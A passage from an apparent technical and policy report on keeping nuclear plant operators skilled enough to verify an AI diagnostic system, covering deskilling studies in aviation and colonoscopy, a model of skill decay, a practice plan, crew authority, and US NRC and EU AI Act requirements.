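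The best evidence on how fast such skills fade comes from pilots. Mengelkoch and colleagues (1971) trained pilots to fly on instruments, stopped their flying for four months and then tested them. Hand-eye skills had lasted well, but the pilots had become much worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of the next step and recognising abnormal situations. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) asked whether automation has a similar effect on pilots who still fly regularly. They put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and switched off different parts of the automation.

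The pilots' hand flying was rusty but mostly intact, although only two of the 16 ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (the display that shows a pilot which way to steer) turned off. They did worse at navigating without the flight computer. Nearly all could still tune the radio equipment and fly to a beacon, but six flew the wrong heading after breaking off an approach, three descended below the permitted minimum, and only one completed the exercise without an error.

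The experimenters also made each pilot's altimeter lag and disabled the warning for that fault. All 16 pilots noticed that something was wrong. Five did not check the other altimeters in the cockpit, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. Seven of the 11 who did check also strayed. An operator with a drifted radiation monitor faces much the same task. Noticing an odd reading helps only if she compares it with another instrument and acts on the result.

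On this evidence, diagnosis fades faster than manual control. A 1998 review cited in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) also found that unused skills decay faster in mental tasks than in physical ones. It is less clear how quickly knowledge of the plant fades. The pilots remembered how the radio equipment worked but lost track of where they were and what came next, so factual knowledge may outlast the ability to use it at the right moment. However, Casner and colleagues did not test knowledge separately. They also had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group that had flown without automation, so they could not measure how much skill the pilots had lost.

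### Lost skill or lost track

An operator can also fail because she has not been following the plant. She may know how to diagnose a leak but be unable to do it when she takes over from the machine in minute 8, with both levels already moving. More practice would not solve this problem, but a better display or a longer handover might.

Casner and colleagues tried to measure how closely pilots followed the flight by asking them about every two minutes what they were thinking about. With the flight computer navigating, the pilots were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20% of the time, against 5% without it. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors, and mind wandering accounted for about 30% of the differences in errors between pilots. Casner and colleagues suspect that these pilots had stopped following the computer's work and so lost the skill. But the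 same pilots may have paid less attention during the test, and a correlation among 16 people cannot separate the two explanations.

A plant can use a simulator to tell whether an operator needs practice in diagnosis or had only lost track of the plant's state. In one run, the diagnostic system fails partway through a steam generator tube leak and the operator takes over. In another, the system is off from the start and she follows the leak from the first alarm. If she does badly only in the first run, she had lost track of the plant, but if she does badly in both, she needs practice. A third run, in which the system works but names the wrong steam generator, tests whether she defers to it.

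### Recent practice and long experience

Long experience does not stop manual skill from declining without recent practice. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a precision approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience or time since flight school. Random selection matters because confident pilots are more likely to volunteer for such a test.

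In *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues compared two extreme groups: 27 long-haul captains, who had averaged 3.4 landings in the previous 30 days, and 30 short-haul first officers, who had averaged 16.6. Seven captains (25.9%) and two first officers (6.7%) flew outside the limits for a pilot's licence, although the captains had more than four times as many flying hours. The captains were also 20 years older on average and flew a much heavier aircraft, so practice may not explain the whole difference.

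These results are consistent with the finding that hand-flying skill lasts, because Casner and colleagues counted large deviations, while the other two studies measured how closely pilots held the ideal path. Similarly, an operator who is out of practice may keep a generator's level within its limits but let it swing, which makes a slow leak harder to see.

Operators may not notice their own skills declining. In *Diminishing Skills?*, Gillen (2010) had 30 airline pilots fly five basic manoeuvres without automation, and the pilots fell below the standard for an airline pilot's certificate. Haslbeck and colleagues note that the pilots had rated themselves higher than they performed. A plant therefore can't rely on asking operators whether they can still diagnose a leak.

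### The colonoscopy studies

The closest evidence on detection comes from doctors who look for growths in the bowel. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI detection system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They measured how often the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in colonoscopies done without AI. The rate fell from 28.4% in the three months before the system arrived to 22.4% in the three months after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

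A before-and-after comparison can't show that AI caused the drop, because other things changed too. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, partly because Poland had suspended a screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the extra workload might be responsible. The two centres with the highest detection rates beforehand also had the largest drops, which could happen by chance if those centres had had an unusually good three months.

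Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex and still found a decline. However, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of the colonoscopies they did with AI, also below the original 28.4%. Either the doctors' own skill had declined by more than the AI could make up for, or something else, such as a different mix of patients, had lowered detection in both groups.

This was the only direct evidence of lost skill when Sánchez reviewed the research on AI in diagnosis. A newer trial did not find a lasting loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients in the first phase, 26.7% in the second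 and 27.2% in the third. None of these changes was statistically significant.

The timing of the tests may explain the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary. If so, the Polish doctors may have lost attention or effort more than skill. Even a temporary effect would be a concern at a plant, because an outage of the diagnostic system would come while operators were still using it regularly, as the Polish doctors were with AI. The Norwegian trial was also too small to rule out a moderate loss.

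None of these studies tested plant operators. Morrow and Hughes Green expect the problem in new reactors but give no measurements. Gan and Gan draw their evidence of weaker unaided performance from medicine and aviation, and cite nuclear power only for its rules on practice. The evidence justifies testing operators, but it does not show how quickly they will lose the ability to diagnose a tube leak.

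### Operators who never worked as initiators

All 16 pilots in Casner and colleagues' experiment had practised hand flying extensively early in their training. The researchers warn that their findings may no longer hold if airlines reduce that training. The same caution applies to the generation of operators Bainbridge and Bye worry about, who may start work at a plant where the machine already makes the diagnoses. Refresher sessions designed to maintain a skill may be too short to teach it to them.

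Working with a good aid does not necessarily teach the skill either. In the Norwegian trial, the seven less experienced doctors found polyps in 31.9% of patients before they had AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after it was removed. The improvement from the first phase to the last almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between the individual doctors, so using the AI had not improved their unaided skill or visibly harmed it. This result is less certain because some of them did few colonoscopies in the last phase.

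A new operator should therefore start as an initiator in the simulator. She would diagnose leaks, broken pipes and faulty instruments by hand until she reached the plant's target for unaided detection, before working with the diagnostic system. The owner may have to ask for this explicitly, since Morrow and Hughes Green expect that developers or vendors may run the training for some new reactors.

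### Why a better machine can leave weaker operators

Gan and Gan give an economic reason why skill may decline. They model an organisation in which people and an automated checker look for errors together. In the tube leak case, the error would be a fault in the plant and the checker would be the diagnostic system. When that system is down, the crew has to find the fault alone.

The model measures the ability to find errors with a standard index called d′ (d-prime):

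d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The hit rate is the share of real faults that people find, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases in which they report a fault. The function z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. An operator who finds 75% of faults and raises a false alarm in 5% of sound cases has a d′ of 0.674 + 1.645, or about 2.32. The measure includes false alarms because an operator who reported a leak every time would never miss one.

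If the sources of evidence are independent, their contributions add up once d′ is squared:

d′² = baseline + human skill + checker.

The baseline, 0.25 in the illustration, is what people could detect without special training. During an outage, the checker contributes nothing. Skill fades by 15% per period unless practice or training renews it. The organisation pays for the amounts of practice and training that minimise its total cost, including the harm from missed errors. The table shows the results after a long time without outages, with false alarms held at 5%.

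| Automated checker | Routine work kept for practice | Human skill | Errors found while it works | Found at the start of an outage | Found after 10 periods of outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less informative | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| More informative | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

With the best checker, the organisation finds nearly every error while the checker works, but misses almost four in five when it fails. This happens because a good checker leaves little for human skill to add, which weakens the case for practice. From a skill of 0.48, one more unit of skill would raise detection from 53% to 64% with the weakest checker, but only from 99.3% to 99.5% with the best. During an outage, the same unit would raise detection from 21.5% to 37%. But while the checker is working, the chance of an outage in the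 next period is only 3%, so the organisation gives that benefit little weight and stops paying for practice.

The managers in the model foresee the loss of skill and accept it because they do better on average, so the loss doesn't depend on anyone being complacent. Over a long history that includes outages, the organisation misses 8.8% of errors with the best checker and 15.0% with the weakest. During outages alone, it misses 41.3% with the best checker and 23.0% with the weakest. Gan and Gan chose the numbers for illustration rather than estimating them from data, so the table shows that such a reversal is possible, but not how large it would be in a plant.

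The result depends on several assumptions, including that human skill and the checker are substitutes. If skilled people got more out of a good checker than unskilled people did, a better checker could make skill more valuable. In the model, the two are substitutes whenever the organisation tolerates more than about 2.3% false alarms, or whenever the checker finds at least half of the errors from the baseline evidence alone. The model also assumes that skill is useful while the checker is working. If people mattered only during outages, improving the checker would not by itself reduce the value of their skill.

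For a verifier, the model's most doubtful assumption is that everyone knows when the diagnostic system has failed. If a technician has swapped the radiation monitors, the system keeps running and wrongly reports B with confidence. The operator's skill is then very valuable, even though the system appears to work. An owner who accounted for such cases would pay for more practice than the model suggests.

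The organisation can also stop all practice, which a reactor's owner is not allowed to do. Gan and Gan calculate the cost of requiring that people always be able to find at least half of the errors without the checker. With the two weaker checkers, this requirement adds nothing to the cost, because those organisations already meet it. With the best checker, it adds about 15%.

### How much skill to hold in reserve

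If an owner waits until the diagnostic system fails to retrain the operators, the crew will have to rely on the skill it already has until the training takes effect.

In Gan and Gan's example, operators need a skill of 1 throughout the outage, they lose 10% of their skill per period, and training takes effect four periods after the outage starts. Their existing skill has to cover the first four decisions, and it shrinks three times between the first and the fourth.

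| Decision | Starting from a skill of 1 | Starting from a skill of 1.372 |
|---|---|---|
| At the start of the outage | 1.000 | 1.372 |
| One period later | 0.900 | 1.235 |
| Two periods later | 0.810 | 1.111 |
| Three periods later | 0.729 | 1.000 |

The operators therefore need to start with 37% more skill than the requirement (1/0.9³ = 1.372). In general, the starting skill they need equals the requirement divided by sⁿ, where s is the share of skill that survives each period and n is the number of periods the crew has to wait after the first decision.

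With the baseline of 0.25 and 5% false alarms, a crew needs a skill of 8.31 to find 90% of faults without the machine. A crew that starts at that level will find only about 81% three periods later. To still find 90% by then, it has to start at about 96%.

Training that has already begun reduces the reserve a plant needs. If a course due to finish one period into the outage will add 0.2, the starting stock required in the first example falls from 1.372 to 1.150. Practice during the outage would reduce it further, because operators who have to diagnose every disturbance themselves may regain some skill. Resignations increase it, because the plant immediately loses the skill of any experienced operator who leaves.

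An owner can also reduce the skill the crew needs by changing what they do during an outage of the machine. In Gan and Gan's illustration, accepting 20% false alarms instead of 5% raises detection with the best checker from 21.5% to 50.6% at the start of the outage. This is worthwhile if the crew responds to a suspected fault only by taking an extra water sample, but not if they respond by isolating a generator. Shutting the plant down until the machine is working again avoids some faults, though the crew must still keep the fuel cooled. Plants that can reach a safe state without their operators, one of the classes in the NRC's new Part 53 rules, would need a smaller reserve of skill.

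### What the US practice rules count

US reactor operators already have to stay in practice. Gan and Gan summarise the two main rules, sections 55.53 and 55.59 of the federal nuclear regulations (10 CFR), as they stood in September 2026. To keep an active licence, an operator must perform the job on at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts in each calendar quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of shift work under supervision before returning. Every operator also takes an annual operating test, and the requalification programme includes yearly practice in handling specified abnormal events, on a simulator where needed.

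The shift rule requires 56 or 60 hours a quarter. An operator working as an initiator made many small diagnoses in those hours, such as finding out why a level was drifting or why a pump had started, but a verifier can work the same hours without making any. She stays familiar with the displays, the procedures and her colleagues, but approving proposals probably does little for her ability to diagnose a fault unaided. Large tube leaks were always too rare for operators to get practice with them on shift, so for those the simulator matters more than the shift rule.

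Simulator practice and the annual test help preserve unaided diagnosis only if operators do at least part of them without the diagnostic system. Annual sessions may also be too infrequent. If operators find 90% of faults just after a session, and that rate falls by a tenth of its value each quarter, they will find only about 59% a year later. With quarterly sessions, the rate would fall to about 81% before the next one. These figures are illustrative and assume that each session restores the skill fully.

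Aviation has also had trouble counting the right things. A US airline pilot must make at least three take-offs and landings every 90 days, and in 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to include more manual flying in normal operations. In 2016, government auditors found that the agency could not determine how often pilots flew by hand. A plant can avoid this problem by logging not only an operator's hours on shift but also each diagnosis she makes before seeing the machine's answer.

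### A practice plan

The plan below is illustrative and assumes a plant with 40 operators.

| Practice | How often | Time per operator | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator faults without the diagnostic system | Every quarter | 4 hours | Diagnosis |
| Manual control on shift | Every month | 1 hour | Manual control and knowledge of the plant |
| Own diagnosis before seeing the machine's | Every proposal | Half a minute | Diagnosis |
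| Ten short test cases without the diagnostic system | Every quarter | 40 minutes | Measuring the unaided detection rate |

The simulator faults should vary. Seven of the pilots in Casner and colleagues' experiment said they practised puzzling instrument readings in their regular training, but they handled the faulty instruments no better than the others. The group is small, but the researchers plausibly suggest that airlines may rehearse the same few failures. A plant should include instrument faults, two faults at once, and faults missing from the diagnostic system's list, because the crew is most likely to be on its own in those cases. Operators could practise some diagnoses at a desk instead of in the full simulator, since Casner and colleagues cite good evidence that computer-based simulators can maintain such mental skills.

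During manual periods, the machine's recommendations should be hidden as well as its controls switched off. Most of the pilots studied by Casner and colleagues sometimes flew with the autopilot off, but nearly all of them kept the flight director on and followed its commands. Casner and colleagues think this probably does not keep a pilot's instrument scanning sharp. An operator who moves a valve by hand but follows a recommendation on the screen gets the same incomplete practice. In a running plant, manual periods should take place in calm conditions and on equipment where a mistake would do little harm, such as a storage tank, with a colleague watching and the controller ready to take over. Operators can practise feeding a steam generator by hand in the simulator.

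The third practice is already part of the routine for the leaking tube. It best maintains operators' skill if the plant later tells them which answer was right, not just whether they agreed with the machine.

In each short test case, an operator sees a set of readings and has four minutes, the time allowed for the instrument check, to say what, if anything, is wrong. Half of the cases contain a fault, and all must be new to the operators. If all 40 operators take ten cases each, the plant gets 200 answers on cases with a fault and 200 on cases without. A detection rate of 75% would then have a 95% confidence interval of about 69% to 81%, or somewhat wider because answers from the same person are correlated. The result applies only to the kinds of fault tested, so engineers should choose them from the faults the crew must be able to find.

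Repeating the test also gives the rate of skill loss needed to calculate the reserve. Suppose a group of operators finds 75% of faults, then 65% two quarters later after little practice, with 5% false alarms both times. Their d′² falls from 5.38 to 4.12. Subtracting the baseline of 0.25 gives a fall in skill from 5.13 to 3.87, so they kept about 87% of it each quarter. If new training needs four quarters to take effect, the plant needs a reserve of about 1.5 times the requirement. With 200 faults, a ten-point drop is only slightly larger than chance could produce, so the plant should combine several rounds of tests rather than rely on one pair.

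The average can hide an operator who finds very little, and ten cases are too few to judge her. Anyone who scores poorly should take more cases before the plant draws a conclusion. If she still scores poorly, she can return by working under supervision, as the federal rules already prescribe for operators who have missed too many shifts. She should spend the supervised hours making diagnoses without the machine until she reaches the target detection rate.

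## Setting authority, staffing and legal duties

An operator who has kept her skill and spots a wrong diagnosis also needs the authority to act on it. In the routine for the leaking tube, two operators each enter a diagnosis and the supervisor decides. The routine doesn't specify whether the supervisor may switch the diagnostic system off, or who answers to the regulator if everyone was wrong. A plant should settle these points in writing before the machine proposes its first action, because a crew with 20 minutes can't spend five of them working out who is in charge. Morrow and Hughes Green warn that an unclear division of responsibility can lead to hesitation or conflicting actions at critical moments.

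The table gives illustrative answers for the proposal to isolate a steam generator.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who may approve the proposal? | The supervisor, after both operators have entered a diagnosis |
| Who may reject it? | Either operator can put it on hold; only the supervisor can dismiss it |
| Who may override an action? | The supervisor, once the written conditions are met; any operator may shut the reactor down without asking |
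| Who may switch the diagnostic system off? | The supervisor, without asking an engineer or the supplier; an engineer must test it before it returns to service |
| Who decides when crew and machine disagree? | The supervisor, from the readings; the machine's answer is not a vote |
| Who answers for a wrong approval? | The owner answers to the regulator; the operators and supervisor answer for how they checked |

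A hold on a proposed action needs a deadline, because a leaking steam generator, for example, keeps filling while the crew debates what to do. The plant should also list what else stops working when the supervisor switches off the system that proposes actions. A supervisor who has to phone the supplier for permission to switch it off will probably leave it running even when it is misleading the crew.

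No US federal agency licenses chemical plant operators. But the federal process safety rule requires written procedures that assign responsibility for emergency shutdown to qualified operators, which answers one of the six questions.

### Responsibility without the means to meet it

It is fair to hold a person responsible for a decision only if she could have made a different one. The slow crews needed 22.4 minutes to check and isolate B, but the original time budget allowed only 20. If a supervisor in one of those crews skips the instrument check to meet the deadline, the fault lies in the budget, and the designer could have found the shortfall years earlier by adding up the times. An operator whose screen shows only B's readings lacks the information to find a leak in A. Even if she sees A filling, she can't choose differently without the authority to hold the proposal.

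The arrangement is unsafe as well as unfair. The owner relies on a check that nobody can carry out, and if an investigation stops at blaming the operator, the display or time limit that caused the error stays in place for the next crew. Blaming her also does little for the plant, since the experiments described earlier found little sign that telling people they were responsible made them check more carefully.

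An owner can test any written duty by asking whether the slowest crew, with the displays as built and the authority as written, could have refused a wrong proposal in time. If not, the owner has to change the arrangement or stop relying on the crew for that check. A supervisor who had the time, the authority to refuse and two conflicting entries in front of him should still answer for approving without reading them.

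### Who may work the controls of a US reactor

Existing US plants hold their licences under Part 50 of the federal nuclear regulations. Their owners may let only licensed operators and senior operators manipulate the controls. A senior operator may also direct the other operators, so the supervisor in the running example would need a senior operator's licence. *Conditions of licenses*, in the government's online edition of its regulations (eCFR), limits each operator's or senior operator's licence to one facility and the controls named in the licence.

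The NRC defines "controls" narrowly, as equipment whose manipulation directly affects the reactor's power level or reactivity (roughly, how readily the chain reaction speeds up or slows down). Control rods clearly qualify, but it is doubtful that B's steam valves do, particularly once the reactor has shut down. Under Part 50, operating other equipment that may affect power or reactivity requires the "knowledge and consent" of a licensed person at the controls.

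These rules apply to people and don't settle whether software that closes a valve is manipulating controls. Automatic systems have shut reactors down for decades without an operator's licence. A learned system's authority to act has to come from the NRC's approval of the plant's design and safety analysis.

Part 50 also sets minimum crews. A site with one running reactor needs at least two senior operators and two operators on shift. Two running reactors with a shared control room need at least two senior operators and three operators. A senior operator has to be in the control room while a reactor runs, and a licensed person has to be at the controls. The crew table stops at three reactors. According to the law firm K&L Gates, owners of small or multi-reactor plants who want a different crew under Part 50 or Part 52 (the other traditional licensing route) need exemptions. The NRC staff slides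 *Advanced Reactor Operator Licensing* (2026) list alternatives to the minimum crews among the new regulatory questions that advanced reactors raise.

### What Part 53 requires

Part 53 is a newer licensing route that allows the owner to justify the crew by analysis. It is optional and took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. Section 53.730, eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*, requires the design to reflect "state-of-the-art human factors engineering principles" wherever people do work that supports safety or emergency response. The section sets no numerical limit, such as a maximum miss rate, so an applicant has to persuade NRC reviewers that the design is good enough.

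The applicant must also describe the roles and responsibilities of people and automation and, as the NRC proposed in 2024, submit a function allocation for the plant's safety functions. An allocation table like the one for the tube leak would fit naturally in that submission. The text doesn't require the applicant to distinguish consent from veto mode, but an applicant should, since "automation closes B's valves" could describe either.

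Two further requirements matter when the crew disagrees with the machine. Licensed operators must be able to start a reactor shutdown immediately "from their location", which would allow for an off-site control room. The staffing plan must also show how the crew can reach someone with engineering expertise in a situation that procedures and training don't cover. That person doesn't have to be in the control room, so the owner should check that an engineer can answer within the 20 minutes.

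Part 53 is looser than Part 50 for equipment other than controls. Under eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*, people may operate such equipment while a licensed person monitors plant conditions, and they no longer need that person's consent. An owner who wants the licensed person to be able to stop a colleague or a machine from closing a valve must therefore write that authority into the plant's procedures.

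### Two classes of plant

eCFR's *General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements* divides Part 53 plants into two classes. A self-reliant-mitigation facility can limit the consequences of an accident without operator action. Every other plant is an interaction-dependent-mitigation facility. The table draws on these sections and on the copy of the final rule at CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces federal regulations.

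| | Interaction-dependent | Self-reliant |
|---|---|---|
| Who may manipulate the controls | Operators and senior operators whom the NRC licenses individually | Generally licensed reactor operators |
| Crew size | The owner proposes numbers, positions and qualifications, and supports them with human factors analysis | Enough people to monitor fuelled reactors continually, with somebody responsible at all times |
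| Repeat examination | At least every 24 months | At an interval that the owner proposes and the NRC approves |
| Means to shut down immediately | Required | Required |

The rule itself grants a general licence, without an individual application, to anyone whose job at such a plant may involve manipulating the controls and who observes the licence's restrictions. The owner trains and examines these people under NRC-approved programmes and reports their names once a year. The NRC can suspend an individual's licence.

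A plant must meet five criteria to count as self-reliant. It must meet its safety limits without human action, and its risk assessment, function allocation and accident analysis must not depend on people. The fourth criterion, which concerns verifiers most, is that the plant may rely only on features that credible human errors can't disable, and that equipment failures must not credibly require manual operation. A plant whose operators could cut back its emergency injection, as they did at Three Mile Island, would fail this criterion unless it had built-in protection against that mistake.

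The reactor in the running example would be interaction-dependent, because somebody has to choose and isolate the leaking generator. Letting the learned system isolate it automatically would not obviously change the reactor's class. The designer would have to show that the plant met its limits with that system in control, and that the crew couldn't credibly defeat it. Locking the crew out would help with the second point but would leave nobody to reopen B after a wrong diagnosis.

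Interaction-dependent plants also need a programme to keep operators in practice. Part 53 lets the owner decide what the programme contains, subject to NRC approval, whereas the older rules require operators to work a set number of shifts. An owner could therefore count the diagnoses operators make unaided instead of the hours they work.

### Automatic load changes

Part 53 is most explicit about a machine's authority in its rules on load following, in which a plant automatically changes its output in response to outside signals, such as a request from the electricity grid. There must be a way to immediately refuse any demand that could threaten safe operation or that the state of the equipment rules out. According to eCFR, any one of these is enough: a protection system with stricter limits than the safety analysis relies on, an automated control system, or a licensed operator.

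An owner can therefore arrange for power to rise and fall without a person approving or vetoing each change. During load following, the requirement that a licensed person monitor the plant while other equipment moves also lapses, but the staffing rules still apply. The justification is similar to that for ordinary controllers, since requests to change output are frequent and a machine can check them against fixed limits. Load following is a poor precedent for isolating B, where the hard part is the diagnosis. The rule also does not settle whose decision stands when the control system accepts a demand and the operator objects. The owner should give the operator final authority to refuse, because wrongly holding output steady is usually safer than wrongly changing it.

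All of these rules may change soon. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes a July 2026 proposal that would partly rewrite Parts 50, 52 and 53, among others. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives 26 February 2027 as the planned date for the final version. Hale's *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (2026) reports a further proposal in September that would apply to existing plants as well as new applicants. Applicants should check the current text shortly before filing.

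### Fewer people for more reactors

The argument for smaller crews is largely about cost. Twelve small reactors at separate sites would need 48 licensed people on every shift under the Part 50 minimum. *Addressing work design in future operations of advanced nuclear reactors* (Reegård, Drøivoldsmo and Kwei-Narh, 2024) describes a concept in which three operators run up to 12 units. *Characterizing the Human Factors of Offsite Monitoring and Remote Operation* (Hughes Green, Morrow and colleagues) mentions economies of scale as a reason to expect remotely operated plants.

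There is also a safety argument. Simpler reactors with passive cooling leave the crew less to do. A crew running 12 reactors also sees about 12 times as many disturbances as a crew running one, so its members get more practice at diagnosis, as long as they still make the diagnoses themselves.

The NRC published *Remote Operations for Advanced Reactors* on 13 April 2026, according to its *Research Information Letters* (2026). The report examines control from a central facility and hybrid arrangements that split the work between on-site and off-site staff, according to Morrow and Hughes Green. It provides a technical basis and recommendations for future guidance, so an applicant can't treat it as permission. The NRC has also asked for comments on remote and autonomous operation in its proposed Part 57 for very small reactors, according to National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework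 for Microreactors*.

One objection is that several reactors may need the crew at once. Suppose each of 12 reactors has two disturbances a year, and each disturbance occupies the crew for an hour. If the disturbances are independent, two will overlap about once in 17 years. But an earthquake, a grid failure or a faulty software update can disturb all 12 reactors together. If the machine then makes one proposal per reactor, and each takes as long to check as the tube leak, 9.5 minutes on average, a crew that checks them one at a time will finish two within 20 minutes and the last after almost two hours. An owner who sizes the crew by its average workload will overlook this delay.

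Reegård and colleagues compared the 12-unit concept with a conventional plant, using design documents and the judgement of two nuclear process experts. The researchers expect better access to information, but also higher mental demands, conflicts between roles, periods of too much and too little work, less variety and less support from colleagues. They plan to test these predictions in simulators. Having fewer colleagues matters for verification because the routine for the leaking tube already uses three people for one reactor. Morrow and Hughes Green add the risk of acting on the wrong unit, which is impossible in a control room with only one unit.

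Remote crews also depend on a communication link. In consent mode, a broken link blocks a correct isolation because the crew can't approve it. Veto mode has a worse problem, because the machine acts unless the crew refuses, and a crew without a link can't refuse. A plant that uses veto mode remotely should make the machine confirm before acting that its message arrived and that a refusal could get back. The owner also has to state who takes charge if the link fails. If that is a maintenance worker on the site, that person needs the licence, displays and practice to do the job.

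Sweden's nuclear regulator says there is not yet any reliable operating experience to support the assumption that small modular reactors need fewer operators. It makes this point in the foreword to *A Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Taxonomy for Small Modular Reactors (SMR)* (Blackett, Olson and Langerak Tottie, 2026), a study it commissioned on the work people will do in these plants. Most of what researchers know about human reliability in nuclear plants comes from manual operation of one reactor from its own control room.

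Blackett and colleagues reviewed the literature, interviewed experts and concluded that early estimates of human error in these plants will probably be very uncertain, though they concede that safer designs can offset part of the uncertainty. They also draw attention to latent errors, mistakes such as a wrongly connected monitor that do no harm until something else goes wrong. Operators who no longer actively control the plant may make fewer mistakes, but they also have less chance to compensate for other people's. Maintenance may then matter more to safety than it does today, so savings in the control room don't justify equal savings in maintenance.

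Small crews are easiest to justify at self-reliant plants, where every reactor can reach a safe state while the crew attends to another. At a plant like the one with generators A and B, the owner should start planning crew size from the largest number of checks that could come due at the same time.

### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of its duties concern high-risk systems. The company that supplies a system is the provider, and the organisation that uses it, here the plant owner, is the deployer.

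Under the EU AI Act, an AI system is generally high-risk if it is a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water. A safety component performs a safety function, or endangers people or property if it fails. A system that diagnoses tube leaks in a power reactor probably qualifies, while a tool that searches old maintenance reports at an engineer's desk probably doesn't. The Act exempts some systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that only improve the result of work a person has already completed. A supplier would have a weak claim to this exemption for a diagnosis that appears after the operators have entered their own, because the supervisor uses the machine's answer in deciding which steam generator to isolate.

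Chemical production isn't on that list, but a chemical plant's system can still be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as pressure equipment, and if EU product law requires an outside body to assess that product.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as appropriate and proportionate, they must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system safely. Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, report serious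 incidents and make sure any input data it controls suit the system's purpose.

Together the two articles nearly meet the fairness test above, since they cover information, authority and support, but time is at most implied. They also leave open how an owner keeps overseers competent, with no set hours of practice, interval for repeat tests, minimum unaided detection rate or procedure for an overseer whose skill has faded. An owner could train operators once, record it and claim to comply, although an inspector could reply that people who can no longer diagnose a leak lack the necessary competence. Awareness of automation bias is a weak requirement, because people in the experiments followed wrong advice even when they knew the aid could err. The Act requires two people to confirm a result separately only for certain biometric identification systems, so a plant that wants two independent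 diagnoses has to require them itself.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to apply in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for products. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

### After a wrong isolation of B

Suppose A was leaking, but a technician had swapped the radiation monitors and the supervisor approved isolating B. The crew first has to recover. If that requires departing from a licence condition, US rules allow reasonable action in an emergency when it is immediately needed to protect the public and no equivalent action within the licence is apparent. A senior operator has to approve the action beforehand, and a machine's recommendation can't replace that approval.

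The signatures on the approval are a poor place to start a later inquiry. The owner holds the plant's licence and answers to the NRC for the maintenance, the display and the crew. The operator and the supervisor hold their own licences, which the NRC can suspend or revoke for reasons that include failing to follow its rules and conduct it judges hazardous to safe operation. A careless approval could fall under those grounds, but an honest mistake made while following an approved procedure gives the NRC much less reason to act. The AI Act places its duties on the provider and the deployer, and an employee who oversees the system is not personally the deployer.

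The next table shows how responsibility would depend on what investigators found. It is an illustration, not legal advice. The US column applies to a plant licensed under Part 53, and the EU column applies once the duties are in force.

| Finding | Who should answer first | US duty | EU duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tested the monitors after reconnecting them | Owner | Maintain the equipment that safety depends on | Suitable input data, Article 26 |
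| The screen showed readings for B only | Supplier and owner | State-of-the-art human factors design | Effective oversight, Article 14 |
| The crew was handling another reactor and had four minutes left | Owner | Sufficient crew, backed by analysis | Necessary support, Article 26 |
| The operator had not diagnosed a leak unaided for three years | Owner | Training and proficiency programmes | Competence and training, Article 26 |
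| The two entries disagreed, there was time for a test, and the supervisor approved anyway | Supervisor, then the owner for how it trained him | Conditions of his licence | None on him personally |

Several findings may be true at once, and investigators can separate them only if the plant has kept the evidence. The log should hold the machine's proposal, the time of each step and the name of whoever approved it, along with the operators' entries and the readings stored with them. It should also record when the crew learned that A was leaking and how long it then took to get permission to reopen B. The owner should keep the log until the inquiry ends, which may take longer than the six months in Article 26.

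## Testing the arrangement and handing over control in stages

Anyone investigating a wrong isolation of B would also ask why the owner had trusted the machine to make proposals at all. The owner can answer if it extended the machine's role in stages and decided beforehand what evidence each stage had to produce. The table gives five stages for the diagnostic system in the running example. All figures for this example are illustrative.

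| Stage | What the machine does | Evidence needed to advance | Signs that call for a step back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Diagnoses simulated faults | It names the right generator in new cases and answers "cannot tell" for faults outside its list | Much worse results on new cases than on training cases |
| Silent running | Diagnoses the real plant and stores its answers out of the crew's sight | A year of plant data with few false reports, every disagreement with the crew explained, and crews that pass a simulator validation | False reports after maintenance or in unusual plant conditions |
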